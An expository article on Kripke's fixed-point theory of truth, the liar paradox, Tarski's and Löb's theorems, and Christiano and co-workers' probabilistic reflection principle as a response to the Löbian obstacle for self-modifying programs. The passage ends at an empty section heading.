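# Kripke's fixed-point theory of truth and its use in reflective reasoning for AI

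## The task: a language or program that can speak of its own truth

Kripke's fixed-point theory of truth is a way to give a language a predicate "true" that applies to the language's own sentences, including those that contain "true". Saul Kripke proposed it in *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975) in response to the liar paradox, the contradiction that arises from a sentence such as "This sentence is not true". His theory leaves some sentences, including this one, without a truth value.

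In 2013 Paul Christiano and co-workers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, proposed a related theory that uses probabilities in place of Kripke's truth-value gaps. They had in mind a program that must judge the reasoning of its own successors. Both theories respond to theorems by Kurt Gödel, Alfred Tarski and Martin Löb, which rule out the obvious ways of building such a program or a language that can speak of its own truth.

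### How a formal language refers to its own sentences

A formal language has a fixed set of symbols and exact rules for combining them into sentences. A formal system adds axioms and mechanical rules of inference, and its theorems are the sentences that have a finite proof from the axioms. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms govern zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and proof by induction.

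PA explicitly deals only with numbers. To let it also describe expressions, Gödel gave every symbol, formula and proof a code number, using a scheme that lets a machine convert expressions to numbers and back. Facts about grammar then become facts about numbers. Negation, for instance, becomes an arithmetical function that takes the code of a formula to the code of its negation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains, an arithmetical formula can express even the relation "x is the code of a proof of the sentence with code y". That formula can be used to define another, Prov(y), which means that the sentence with code y has a proof.

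Write 'A' for the code number of the sentence A, ¬ for "not", → for "if … then" and ↔ for "if and only if". The diagonal lemma is then this: for any formula A(x) with one free variable, there is a mechanical recipe for a sentence D such that the system proves

D ↔ A('D').

For any property the language can express, some sentence is provably equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* proves this by putting a formula's own code number into the formula. Let A(x) be the formula that expresses the property, and let sub(n, m) be the code of the sentence that results from putting the number m into the formula with code n. Let B(x) be the formula A(sub(x, x)), let k be the code of B(x), and let D be the sentence B(k). Written out, D is A(sub(k, k)). Since sub(k, k) is the code of B(k),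 which is D, D holds exactly when A('D') does.

Logicians often say that D "says of itself" that it has property A. Strictly, the lemma shows only that D and A('D') have the same truth value. It does not show that they have the same meaning, but the paradoxes require only the equivalence. For Kripke, Gödel's technique showed self-referential sentences to be "as incontestably legitimate as arithmetic itself", so anyone who wants to solve the liar paradox by banning self-reference would have to ban much of arithmetic too.

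### The liar argument and Tarski's theorem

Now suppose that the language has a truth predicate T(x). The least one expects of it is the truth schema, which has one instance for every sentence A:

T('A') ↔ A.

"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. The Polish logician Alfred Tarski held that a definition of truth is adequate only if every equivalence of this form follows from it, a condition known as "Convention T" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Alfred Tarski*, 2006). The encyclopedia's *Liar Paradox* (2011) splits the equivalence into two rules, "capture" (from A, infer T('A')) and "release" (from T('A'), infer A), which makes it easier to see where each contributes to the paradox.

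The diagonal lemma, applied to the formula ¬T(x), yields a liar sentence L with L ↔ ¬T('L'). The contradiction takes five lines.

1. Either T('L') or ¬T('L'), by the law of excluded middle.
2. Suppose T('L'). Release gives L, and L is equivalent to ¬T('L'). So T('L') and ¬T('L') both hold.
3. Suppose instead ¬T('L'). That is equivalent to L, and capture then gives T('L'). So again both hold.
4. One of the two suppositions must be right, so the contradiction follows with no supposition at all.
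5. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the system proves every sentence, 0 = 1 included.

Tarski turned this argument into a theorem, published in 1933. If a formal system is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, no formula of its own language can serve as T in the truth schema for every sentence. Similarly, no arithmetical formula can pick out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. But the arithmetical formula Prov picks out the provable sentences, so the true sentences and the provable ones cannot be the same. If everything provable is true, some truths therefore have no proof. Gödel first discovered incompleteness this way.

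Tarski's remedy was a hierarchy of languages. The bottom language, L₀, has no truth predicate. L₁ contains L₀ and adds a predicate for truth in L₀, L₂ does the same for L₁, and so on. The liar paradox cannot arise, because each truth predicate covers only the sentences of the language below it.

The drawback of the hierarchy is that it splits "true" into an endless series of different words, which ordinary speech does not fit. In Kripke's example, John Dean asserts that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon asserts the same of Dean, each meaning to include the other's remark. Each remark would then have to stand on a higher level than the other, which is impossible. Yet a listener can often work out who is right. If Dean has made even one true statement about Watergate, Nixon's claim is false. Dean's claim is then true if everything else Nixon said about Watergate was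 false, and false otherwise.

Wording alone is not enough to identify paradoxical sentences. "Most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false" is an ordinary thing for Jones to say. But suppose it is the only thing Jones says about Watergate, and Nixon's assertions about Watergate are evenly split between true and false, apart from one: "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true." Then Jones's sentence is true if and only if it is false. It is paradoxical because of what Nixon happened to say, and Jones may not realize this.

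Kripke read Tarski's theorem as applying only to classical languages, in which every predicate is either true or false of each thing in its range. The theorem does not apply to a language in which "true" is undefined for some sentences.

### Fixed points

A fixed point of an operation is an input that the operation returns unchanged. The operation that turns x into 1 − x has no fixed point if x can only be 0 or 1, since it turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. If x can be any number from 0 to 1, the operation has exactly one fixed point, ½, because 1 − ½ = ½.

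The liar sentence acts like an operation that swaps 1 (true) and 0 (false), since assuming either value implies the other. Defining a truth predicate for a whole language raises the same problem on a larger scale. Each interpretation of "true" determines which sentences are true under it. If those are exactly the sentences the interpretation counts as true, the interpretation is a fixed point and the language has its truth predicate. The liar argument shows that a sufficiently expressive language has no such fixed point if every sentence must be true or false. Kripke and Christiano both allow more candidate interpretations, Kripke by letting sentences be neither true nor false and Christiano by assigning them probabilities.

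### Why a self-modifying program meets Löb's theorem

A program that rewrites itself or builds a successor has to decide whether to rely on conclusions the new program has not yet reached. It cannot check each one in advance, so it needs a general guarantee of the form "whatever my successor proves is true".

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, adapts an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of MIRI. A machine M reasons in a formal system S, and its design permits a certain action only after M has verified a sentence A₀. To speed things up, M builds an assistant that also reasons in S and reports back when it has proved A₀. The report arrives. M can infer from it that A₀ is provable in S, which is Prov('A₀'). The action, however, requires A₀ itself, and to get there M needs an instance of the reflection principle,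 the formal version of "what S proves is true":

Prov('A') → A.

Löb's theorem (1955) shows that S can prove an instance Prov('A') → A only if S also proves A. So M can establish the missing step only when S already proves A₀ without it, in which case the assistant's report saves no work.

The proof resembles the liar argument. It uses three facts about Prov: if S proves a sentence, S also proves that the sentence is provable; S proves the first fact; and S proves that the consequences of provable sentences are provable. Suppose that S proves Prov('A') → A. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence C such that S proves C ↔ (Prov('C') → A).

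1. If C is provable, then so is Prov('C') → A, and so is Prov('C'). Together they yield A. S can carry out this reasoning, so S proves Prov('C') → Prov('A').
2. By supposition S proves Prov('A') → A. Hence S proves Prov('C') → A.
3. But that is equivalent to C, so S proves C, and therefore also Prov('C').
4. Lines 2 and 3 give A.

To certify a successor that uses S, M would have to prove Prov('A') → A for every sentence A, including 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, S would then prove 0 = 1, so S would be inconsistent. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the case where A is a contradiction is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) gives the general lesson that a proof system can prove Prov('A') → A only when it can already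 prove A.

M can still fetch the assistant's proof and check it line by line, although it can already infer the result, and the proof may be too long for any machine to read. Its designers could also let M act on a proof of Prov('A₀') just as it would on a proof of A₀. Weaver accepts that this handles the simple case, but shows that it is not enough for general statements. Let A(n) be the statement "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1". S can prove that every instance of A(n) is provable, because if n is not such a code, a finite check confirms it, and if n is one, S proves everything. But S cannot prove that A(n) holds for every n, because that would be proving its own consistency. A machine that needed to prove a general statement of this kind before acting could not act, even if it had proved that every instance is provable.

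One natural approach is to give M a truth predicate so that it can reason that the assistant's theorems are true. Weaver argues that this would not help, even with a partial predicate of Kripke's kind, because Löb's theorem applies again to the system with the predicate added. If Weaver is right, solving the liar paradox does not by itself give a program grounds for trusting its successor.

A system can certify a weaker one. Let S₀ be PA, let S₁ be S₀ plus every instance of "if S₀ proves A, then A", and build S₂ from S₁ and S₃ from S₂ in the same way. A machine that reasons in S₃ can certify a successor that reasons in S₂, which can certify one in S₁, which can certify one in S₀, where the sequence ends. Starting with a stronger system in this series allows more steps, but the sequence still ends. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the 2013 announcement of Christiano's approach, says that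 the mathematical strength of the proof system tends to step down with each rewrite.

The obstacle concerns only formal proof within a fixed system. Mathematicians have good reasons to believe that PA is consistent, and Gödel's theorem does not weaken them; it shows only that PA cannot supply the proof. A program that acted on evidence short of proof could accept a successor without any theorem about soundness. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) takes roughly this approach, giving up exact self-verification and asking only for approximate trust in the successor over a limited horizon. The difficulty also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form reflective sentences. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) presents the difficulty alongside a related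 result, that no universal procedure can certify proposed self-improvements.

A construction that met both the logicians' needs and the programmers' would have to do five things:

- speak of all its own sentences, including those that contain "true", and not only of sentences on a lower level;
- stay consistent, whatever sentences the diagonal lemma produces;
- decide the ordinary cases, from "It is true that 2 + 2 = 4" to Dean's and Nixon's remarks about each other, whenever the facts settle them;
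- endorse its own reasoning, so that a program can accept a successor with the same proof system and lose no strength;
- be computable, because a program needs a procedure it can run and not only a proof that a suitable interpretation exists.

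## Building Kripke's truth predicate

Tarski's hierarchy keeps a language consistent by giving every use of "true" a level in advance. Kripke objected that speakers seldom know enough to choose the right level. If Dean says that all of Nixon's remarks about Watergate are false, Dean's "false" must have a higher level than any "true" or "false" in those remarks. But one of them may be "Haldeman told the truth when he said that Dean lied", and its level depends on what Haldeman and Dean said. If Dean guesses too low, his statement doesn't apply to that remark.

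Kripke wanted a sentence to "seek its own level", as high as the facts about other people's remarks require. Allowing this carries the risk that Jones ran, of uttering a paradox without noticing. The story goes that Bertrand Russell once asked G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth, and took Moore's "no" for the only falsehood Moore had ever uttered. If everything else Moore said was true, Russell missed that the "no" was paradoxical rather than false.

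### The operation and its stages

Kripke starts with a language whose predicates are all fully defined and adds a predicate T. An interpretation of T consists of two sets with no common members, the extension E and the antiextension F. T is true of everything in E, false of everything in F, and undefined for everything else.

Sentences that contain T may now lack a truth value, so the language needs rules for compounds with undefined parts. Kripke mainly used the strong Kleene rules, which come from the logician Stephen Kleene:

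- ¬A is true if A is false, false if A is true, and otherwise undefined.
- "A or B" is true if at least one part is true, false if both are false, and otherwise undefined.
- "A and B" is true if both parts are true, false if at least one is false, and otherwise undefined.
- "Everything is such that …" is true if every instance is true, false if at least one instance is false, and otherwise undefined.

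"Undefined" is not a third truth value here. In Kripke's view an undefined sentence is meaningful but fails to make a statement.

Given E and F, the rules classify each sentence as true, false or undefined. E′ is the set of true sentences, and F′ is the set of false sentences together with everything that is not a sentence. J is the operation that turns (E, F) into (E′, F′). T is a truth predicate for its own language exactly when (E, F) is a fixed point of J, meaning that J returns the pair unchanged.

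To find a fixed point, we start at stage 0 with E and F both empty, so that T is wholly undefined. Applying J gives the E and F of stage 1, applying it again gives those of stage 2, and so on. Kripke compares this to teaching someone the word "true" with the single instruction to call a sentence true just when they are willing to assert it. A learner who accepts "Snow is white" can call that sentence true. If a certain newspaper printed it, the learner can then assert "Some sentence in that newspaper is true", and then call that sentence true as well.

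The construction works because J is monotone, which means that adding sentences to E and F never removes any from E′ or F′. A Kleene rule assigns a truth value only when the defined parts determine it, whatever values the undefined parts might later receive. For example, "Snow is white or B" is true because its first half is true, and it stays true whatever happens to B. Since the same holds for every rule, enlarging E and F can give an undefined sentence a truth value but can never reverse or remove an existing one. Stage 0 is empty, so stage 1 includes it. Applying J to both preserves the inclusion, so stage 2 includes stage 1, and so on.

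The construction has to continue past the finite stages. In the endless list "Snow is white", "'Snow is white' is true", "''Snow is white' is true' is true" and so on, each sentence gets its truth value one stage after the sentence before it, so no finite stage settles "Every sentence on this list is true". The next stage, ω, therefore takes as its E the union of the Es from all the finite stages, and as its F the union of the Fs. The sentence about the list is true at that stage. J then produces stages ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, with another union at each later limit. Kripke pointed out in 1975 that nobody had yet properly defined Tarski's hierarchy beyond its finite levels.

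The process must eventually reach a fixed point. Until it does, each step gives a truth value to at least one new sentence, and no sentence ever loses its value. The sentences of the language form a set, but the ordinals, which index the stages, are too numerous to form one, so at some stage J must return its input unchanged. This stage is the least fixed point, because every fixed point includes the empty stage 0 and, since J is monotone, every later stage too.

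Kripke's truth predicate can be built without ordinals. *The Central Theorems of Kripke's Theory of Truth*, a course handout from MIT, defines the truths of the least fixed point as the smallest set of sentences that satisfies twelve closure rules, such as "if A is in the set, so is T('A')". Fitting (1986) leaves the ordinal stages to the end of *Notes on the Mathematical Aspects of Kripke's Theory of Truth*, partly because they reach only certain fixed points and Kripke's theory uses all of them.

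### Seven sentences

Suppose Dean has said two things about Watergate: that there was a break-in, which is true, and that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false. Nixon has said that there was no break-in and that everything Dean says about Watergate is false. The level of a sentence is the first stage at which it has a truth value.

| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
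| Snow is white | true | true | true | 0 |
| "Snow is white" is true | undefined | true | true | 1 |
| Snow is white, or the liar sentence | true | true | true | 0 |
| Nixon: everything Dean says is false | undefined | false | false | 1 |
| Dean: everything Nixon says is false | undefined | undefined | true | 2 |
| The liar | undefined | undefined | undefined | none |
| The truth-teller | undefined | undefined | undefined | none |

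At stage 1, T is true of Dean's remark about the break-in. That counterexample makes Nixon's general claim false, whatever the truth value of Dean's other remark. Dean's general claim still has no truth value at stage 1, because Nixon's had none at stage 0 and T is therefore still undefined for it. At stage 2, T is false of both of Nixon's remarks, so Dean's general claim is true. What the two men said determines the levels 1 and 2, so nobody has to assign them.

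If the two general claims were all that either man had said about Watergate, neither claim would get a truth value at any stage, because each would need the other to have one first.

The liar sentence L is equivalent to ¬T('L'), so L gets a truth value only if T is already defined for L. T is undefined for L at stage 0, so L is undefined, and it stays undefined at every later stage. L has no truth value in any other fixed point either, because if it were true it would be false, and if it were false it would be true.

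The value of the truth-teller, "This sentence is true", also depends on itself, but here the starting point matters. If we put the sentence in E or F at the outset, it stays there at every later stage. *The Central Theorems of Kripke's Theory of Truth* shows that, with several truth-tellers, a single fixed point can make the first true and the second false and leave the third undefined.

Kripke calls a sentence grounded if it has a truth value in the least fixed point, and ungrounded otherwise. A sentence is paradoxical if it has no truth value in any fixed point. The first five sentences in the table are grounded. The truth-teller is ungrounded but not paradoxical. The same is true of Dean's and Nixon's general claims when the two men say nothing else, since Dean's claim is true in one fixed point and Nixon's is true in another. The liar is paradoxical. Philosophers had talked of "groundedness"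 before, but Kripke believed his was the first rigorous definition.

Some ungrounded sentences have only one value they could take. Kripke's example is his sentence (12):

(12) Either (12) or its negation is true.

(12) says that either (12) or its negation is true. If (12) were false, its negation would be true, which would make (12) true as well. No fixed point can therefore make (12) false, but some make it true, because its first half holds once (12) is in E. Kripke calls a fixed point intrinsic if it never gives a sentence a value that conflicts with its value in another fixed point. Some intrinsic fixed points make (12) true, but none gives the truth-teller a value, because either value would conflict with its value in some other fixed point. *A Theory of Truth* notes that the same idea appeared independently in computer science.

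### Which fixed point, and which rules

Building a truth predicate this way requires choosing among the fixed points. The least fixed point involves no arbitrary choices, and Kripke thought it was probably the most natural model of the ordinary concept of truth, but it leaves (12) without a truth value. A maximal fixed point is one that no other fixed point extends, so it must arbitrarily make each truth-teller true or false. There is no largest fixed point, because two that disagree about a truth-teller have no common extension. There is, however, a largest intrinsic fixed point, which assigns every truth value it can without an arbitrary choice. Fitting reaches it from above by starting with the truth values on which all the maximal fixed points agree, then applying J repeatedly and dropping whatever does not survive. Fitting compares this process to forgetting, and the stages that lead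 up to the least fixed point to learning.

The choice of rules matters more to a program that is supposed to endorse its own reasoning. The Kleene rules handle generalizations poorly. "Every true sentence is true" is undefined because its instance for the liar is undefined. "No sentence is true together with its negation" is also undefined. Its instance for the liar is ¬(T('L') and T('¬L')), in which both parts are undefined, and no instance is false, so the generalization has no truth value. The fixed point is consistent, but nobody can truly say so in the language. Christiano and co-workers later set out to replace these gaps.

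Kripke's alternative is supervaluation, a method he took from Bas van Fraassen. A completion of T extends E and F until T is true or false of everything. A sentence counts as true if classical logic makes it true under every completion, false if it is false under every completion, and undefined otherwise. This method is also monotone, since a larger E and F leave fewer completions to check, so the construction runs as before. "L or ¬L" is now true, as is every other theorem of classical logic. The general statement that every theorem of pure logic is true is also true, a limited form of self-endorsement that the Kleene rules cannot provide.

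Whether "No sentence is true together with its negation" is true depends on which completions count. If all completions count, some put both L and ¬L into the extension of T, so the sentence stays undefined. If only consistent completions count, it is true. A stricter version admits only completions that contain exactly one of each sentence and its negation. This also makes "Of every sentence and its negation, one is true" true, although the fixed point still contains neither L nor ¬L, and Kripke advises caution in reading that sentence. Stern (2018), in *Supervaluation-Style Truth Without Supervaluations*, leaves this version aside because it makes some sentences true that are false when T is interpreted by its actual extension.

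The general drawback of supervaluation is that the truth of a sentence is no longer determined by the truth of its parts. "L or ¬L" is true although neither half is. The Kleene rules evaluate a sentence from its parts, but supervaluation requires checking all the admissible completions, which Stern calls opaque. A technical drawback, which Dopico, Nicolai and Stern explain in *Supervaluation-Style Truth Revisited* (2025), is that no list of axioms can single out exactly the supervaluation fixed points over the standard natural numbers, because these fixed points are too complex to define. A list of axioms can do this for the Kleene fixed points.

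Stern proposed a compromise in which we accept whatever follows, by first-order logic and arithmetic, from the sentences that the Kleene rules make true. Dopico and colleagues found counterexamples to some of the original claims and had to split the proposal into two versions. One version can accept A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on without accepting that A holds of every number. The other allows fixed points that contain a disjunction even when neither half is true and neither logic nor arithmetic supports it. Every option seems to have some drawback, and Kripke declined to recommend any one scheme.

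A builder who dislikes gaps can also remove them at the end. Take a finished fixed point, keep E, and make T false of everything outside it. Kripke calls this "closing off" T. Every predicate is then fully defined and classical logic applies throughout. The liar lies outside E, so ¬T('L') is now true. But so is L, which is equivalent to it, and one can truly assert both the liar sentence and the statement that it is not true. The truth schema survives in a weaker form:

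(T('A') or T('¬A')) → (T('A') ↔ A).

In the closed-off language, T agrees with truth for the sentences that had a truth value before the closing off. For the rest, the two can differ, because T still describes the language as it was with gaps. Expressing truth in the closed-off language requires a new predicate in a metalanguage, a language used to describe another language.

### How far the process runs

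Kripke reports that if the starting language is that of arithmetic, the process first reaches a fixed point at the first nonrecursive ordinal. A recursive ordinal is the length of some ordering of natural numbers that a program can compute. For example, putting all the even numbers before all the odd ones gives an ordering of length ω + ω. The first nonrecursive ordinal is the smallest ordinal that no program can represent in this way. Meadows's *Infinitary Tableau for Semantic Truth* gives a direct proof of Kripke's result.

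A lemma in Speranski's *On Kripke's theory of truth* shows why the process cannot stop sooner. It gives a computable function that takes a notation for any recursive ordinal and returns a sentence whose level is the next ordinal. The process therefore adds new sentences after every recursive stage.

The resulting set of truths is correspondingly hard to compute. According to Speranski (2017), John Burgess proved that the least fixed point is Π¹₁-complete under the Kleene rules and under certain forms of supervaluation. A set is Π¹₁ if it can be defined by a formula that begins "for every set of numbers" and otherwise uses only arithmetic, and it is complete if it is as hard to compute as any Π¹₁ set. No program can list the members of a Π¹₁-complete set. Choosing a different fixed point doesn't avoid the difficulty, because Π¹₁ and its mirror image Σ¹₁ are the lowest complexities in Burgess's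 survey, which Kremer summarizes.

Part of this difficulty comes from arithmetic rather than from T, since stage 0 already contains every truth of arithmetic, and by Gödel's theorem no program can list those either. Particular cases can still be easy. The argument between Dean and Nixon took three stages and a handful of facts. But no program can tell, in general, whether a sentence that has no value yet will get one at a later stage.

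### Saying that the liar is not true

The construction never makes the liar true, so in a plain sense the liar is not true, but we cannot say so in the language with gaps. The obvious way to say it, ¬T('L'), has the same status as L and is therefore undefined. Gaifman (1992) calls this the "strong liar" and considers it an entirely different problem from the ordinary paradox. Gaps resolve the ordinary paradox, but they leave us with a true conclusion that we seem unable to express without repeating the sentence whose truth we are denying.

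A stronger negation would not help. Suppose that "NOT A" is true whenever A is false or undefined. At stage 0, "'Snow is white' is true" is undefined, so its NOT would be true. At stage 1 its NOT would have to become false, so J would no longer be monotone. The diagonal lemma would also supply a liar built with NOT, and there would then be no fixed point, since leaving this liar undefined would make it true. The restriction that guarantees a fixed point therefore also keeps this fact about the liar out of the language.

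"Grounded" and "paradoxical" are outside the language as well, because Kripke defined them in set theory, the first using the least fixed point and the second using all fixed points. He argued that this was acceptable because "true" is an everyday word, whereas nobody talks of groundedness until philosophers reflect on the paradoxes. But he conceded that the need for a metalanguage may be a weakness of the theory, and wrote that the "ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" remained.

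*A new defense of Tarski's solution to the liar paradox* finds an "internal" hierarchy in Kripke's theory itself. The stages of the construction are one obvious candidate for this hierarchy. Kripke also showed how to recover Tarski's finite levels from T. The predicate "T(x), and x does not contain T" is Tarski's lowest truth predicate, and similar restrictions yield the higher ones. Even together, these predicates cover less than T, which also covers sentences that have no fixed level of their own.

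Glanzberg (2012), in *Complexity and Hierarchy in Truth Predicates*, argues that a further hierarchy is unavoidable but not a serious problem. Someone who reflects on a finished fixed point will notice that the liar sentence L is not true in it. L asserts exactly this, so by this reasoning L is true, and the fixed point does not include this truth. Glanzberg therefore treats the old extension E as an ordinary predicate and runs Kripke's construction again on top of it. The new truth predicate T applies to the statement that L was not in E. The same reflection then applies to the new fixed point, so the process repeats without end.

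Each level in this hierarchy has a truth predicate that applies to that level's own sentences, which makes the hierarchy much milder than Tarski's. Glanzberg accepts it because he thinks truth is a complex property, built up from what words refer to and how sentences combine them, and that we should not expect to capture such a property in a single attempt. The high complexity of the least fixed point supports this view. Glanzberg says that someone who thinks truth is nothing more than the equivalence of A and T('A') cannot use this defence.

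Rosenblatt and Gallovich (2022), in *Paradoxicality in Kripke’s Theory of Truth*, argue, against Kripke, that the language should include the word "paradoxical". Someone who says "Not all statements are paradoxical" may well mean to include that very statement, and two people can call each other's remarks paradoxical just as Dean and Nixon call each other's false. A theory that uses a notion to explain the paradoxes should also be able to express it. They add a predicate Par and interpret it, as Kripke interprets T, in stages that end in a fixed point. Par('A') is true if A is undefined in every fixed point for T that extends the current interpretation. It is false if A is true in all of those fixed points or false in all of them, and otherwise it is undefined.

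One can then truly say in the language that the liar is paradoxical, which removes part of Kripke's reason for a metalanguage. But Par is itself undefined for some sentences. The truth-teller is true in some of the relevant fixed points and undefined in others, so by the definition of Par, "The truth-teller is paradoxical" is undefined and cannot be truly denied. ¬T('L') also remains undefined. *On Languages That Contain Their Own Ungroundedness Predicate* obtains a predicate for "ungrounded" but excludes self-reference through it, so "This sentence is ungrounded" has no counterpart in the formal language.

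## Replacing truth with probability

Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász set out their theory in a 2013 draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) quotes their two complaints about languages with truth-value gaps. Such a language has no predicate that tests whether a sentence is undefined. The gaps also spread well beyond the liar and similar sentences, so "a great number of properties of interest" become undefined.

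Both complaints apply to Kripke's Kleene fixed points. The language cannot contain a predicate true of exactly the undefined sentences, because it could then express NOT, the stronger negation that rules out any fixed point. A larger fixed point leaves fewer gaps but still doesn't allow such a predicate. Supervaluation partly answers the complaint about spreading gaps, because it makes the laws of logic true, but it doesn't allow the predicate either.

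Neither complaint applies to the closed-off language. Every sentence has a truth value, and "Neither A nor its negation is true" holds exactly when A was undefined before the closing off. But as already described, a speaker of this language can assert the liar sentence and deny that it is true. Christiano and co-workers wanted classical logic without this mismatch between what one asserts and what one calls true.

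### Probabilities for sentences

A model of a language is an interpretation that makes every sentence true or false in the classical way. A probability function P is coherent if a total weight of 1 can be distributed over the models so that, for every sentence A, P(A) is the total weight of the models in which A is true. If one model has all the weight, P takes only the values 0 and 1 and amounts to an ordinary assignment of truth values. Theorems of logic are true in every model, so P("L or ¬L") = 1 whatever the value of P(L).

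*Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) gives an equivalent definition without weights: no sentence has a negative probability, logical truths have probability 1, and P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B cannot both be true. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains how to recover models from such rules. The method is to go through all the sentences of the language in some order and, for each one that the earlier choices leave open, toss a biased coin to decide whether to add the sentence or its negation. The chance of adding the sentence is its probability given the choices so far. The result is a complete and consistent theory, which therefore has a model. The probability that the theory contains A is P(A).

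The construction starts with a consistent base theory that includes arithmetic and adds a symbol for probability to its language. P(A) is the number that the function P assigns to the sentence A, and P('A'), with quotation marks, is an expression inside the language that is meant to denote that number. The task is to show that some coherent P fits its own description.

### Giving up exact self-knowledge

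One would like P to describe itself exactly. For every sentence A and all rational numbers a and b:

a < P(A) < b if and only if P(a < P('A') < b) = 1.

No coherent function can satisfy this. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence G that is equivalent to P('G') < 1.

1. Suppose P(G) < 1. Reading the condition from left to right, "P('G') < 1" has probability 1. But that sentence is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1, which contradicts the supposition.
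2. So P(G) = 1, and "P('G') < 1" also has probability 1. Reading the condition from right to left, P(G) < 1, which is again a contradiction.

Christiano's solution is to keep only the direction from left to right:

if a < P(A) < b, then P(a < P('A') < b) = 1.

This is the probabilistic reflection principle. Line 1 of the argument still works, so P(G) must be 1, but line 2 no longer does. The principle keeps a counterpart of capture from the liar argument but drops the counterpart of release.

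A reader of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* objected that one direction alone says very little. Christiano replied that coherence brings most of the other direction back. Suppose P(A) is less than a or greater than b. Then the principle gives probability 1 to a statement that puts P('A') on the same side, so "a ≤ P('A') ≤ b" has probability 0. Turned round, this becomes:

if P(a ≤ P('A') ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(A) ≤ b.

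P can therefore be wrong about its own values only at the boundary of an interval. This happens with G, since P assigns probability 1 to "P('G') < 1" although P('G') is exactly 1. Christiano thought this a modest limitation, and remarked that he never relied on exact comparisons of floating-point numbers when writing code.

Yudkowsky's example in the announcement is the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Let H be equivalent to P('H') < 0.3. If P(H) were above 0.3, "P('H') > 0.3" would have probability 1, so H would have probability 0. If P(H) were below 0.3, "P('H') < 0.3" would have probability 1, and so would H. So P(H) must be exactly 0.3. The principle then gives probability 1 to "P('H') is between 0.2999 and 0.30001", and to the same statement with any narrower interval around 0.3. But "P('H') < 0.3" has probability 0.3, because it is equivalent to H.

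So 30% of the weight lies on models in which P('H') is less than 0.3 by an infinitesimal, a number greater than 0 and smaller than 1/n for every ordinary positive integer n. The real numbers contain no infinitesimals, but no set of first-order axioms about the reals can exclude infinitesimals from every model, and Christiano's theory depends on the models that contain them.

### Why such a function exists

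H also illustrates the existence proof. The relevant operation takes a supposed value x of P(H) and returns the probability H would then have, which is 1 if x is below 0.3 and 0 if x is above 0.3. Its graph jumps from 1 to 0 without meeting the line where output equals input, so the operation seems to have no fixed point.

At x = 0.3, however, the reflection principle requires only that P('H') differ from 0.3 by at most an infinitesimal. H is true if P('H') is slightly below 0.3 and false otherwise. The probability can be divided between these cases in any proportion, so the operation allows every result from 0 to 1 at that point. This fills the jump in the graph with a vertical line, which crosses the line y = x at 0.3.

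The full proof does the same for all sentences at once. Its candidates are the coherent functions over the extended language that give probability 1 to the base theory. Each candidate is a point in a space with one coordinate, from 0 to 1, for every sentence. The set of candidates has three properties that the proof needs:

- It is not empty, because the base theory has a model, and putting all the weight on that model gives a candidate.
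- It is convex, meaning that a weighted average of two candidates is also a candidate.
- It is compact. Every sequence of candidates has a subsequence that converges at every sentence, and the limit is a candidate too.

For each candidate P, let f(P) be the set of candidates Q that give probability 1 to every statement of the form "a < P('A') < b" that is correct about P. If P belongs to f(P), then P satisfies the reflection principle.

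By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, such a P exists if each f(P) is convex and not empty and f has a closed graph. Each f(P) is convex because any average of two functions that give a statement probability 1 also gives it probability 1. To find a member of f(P), we can take a model of the base theory and interpret the new symbol so that its values agree with those of P. This is possible because the axioms of the base theory do not contain the symbol. The existence result needs this restriction, which could matter in applications. In set theory, for instance, one could not use the symbol in the axioms that specify which sets exist.

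A closed graph means that the relation "Q is in f(P)" is preserved under limits. Suppose that P₁, P₂, … converge to P, that Q₁, Q₂, … converge to Q, and that each Qₙ is in f(Pₙ). If a < P(A) < b, then a < Pₙ(A) < b from some n onwards, because the inequalities are strict. Each of those Qₙ gives "a < P('A') < b" probability 1, so Q does too. If the principle allowed a ≤ P(A) ≤ b, the argument would fail, because P(A) could equal a or b while every Pₙ(A) lay just outside the interval. H would also refute that version of the principle, since setting both a and b to 0.3 would give "P('H') = 0.3" probability 1 and H probability 0.

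Kripke's proof relies on monotonicity instead. His operation J only adds truth values, so he can start with no truth values assigned and apply J until nothing changes. The operation for H is not monotone, because raising the input from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Repeating it from 0.2 gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Compactness and convexity still guarantee a fixed point, but they don't provide a series of stages that reaches it. For this reason, Yudkowsky called the theory "nonconstructive" in his announcement.

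Kripke's construction has too many stages for a program to complete, but it defines a particular fixed point, and a person can follow the stages by hand to settle whether Dean's and Nixon's statements are true. Kakutani's theorem doesn't identify a particular solution. For example, a sentence K that is equivalent to P('K') > 0.5 is a probabilistic truth-teller, and it has probability 1 under some functions that satisfy the reflection principle and 0 under others. Kripke's least fixed point leaves the truth-teller undefined, but a coherent probability function must assign K a number.

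### Was the theorem trivial?

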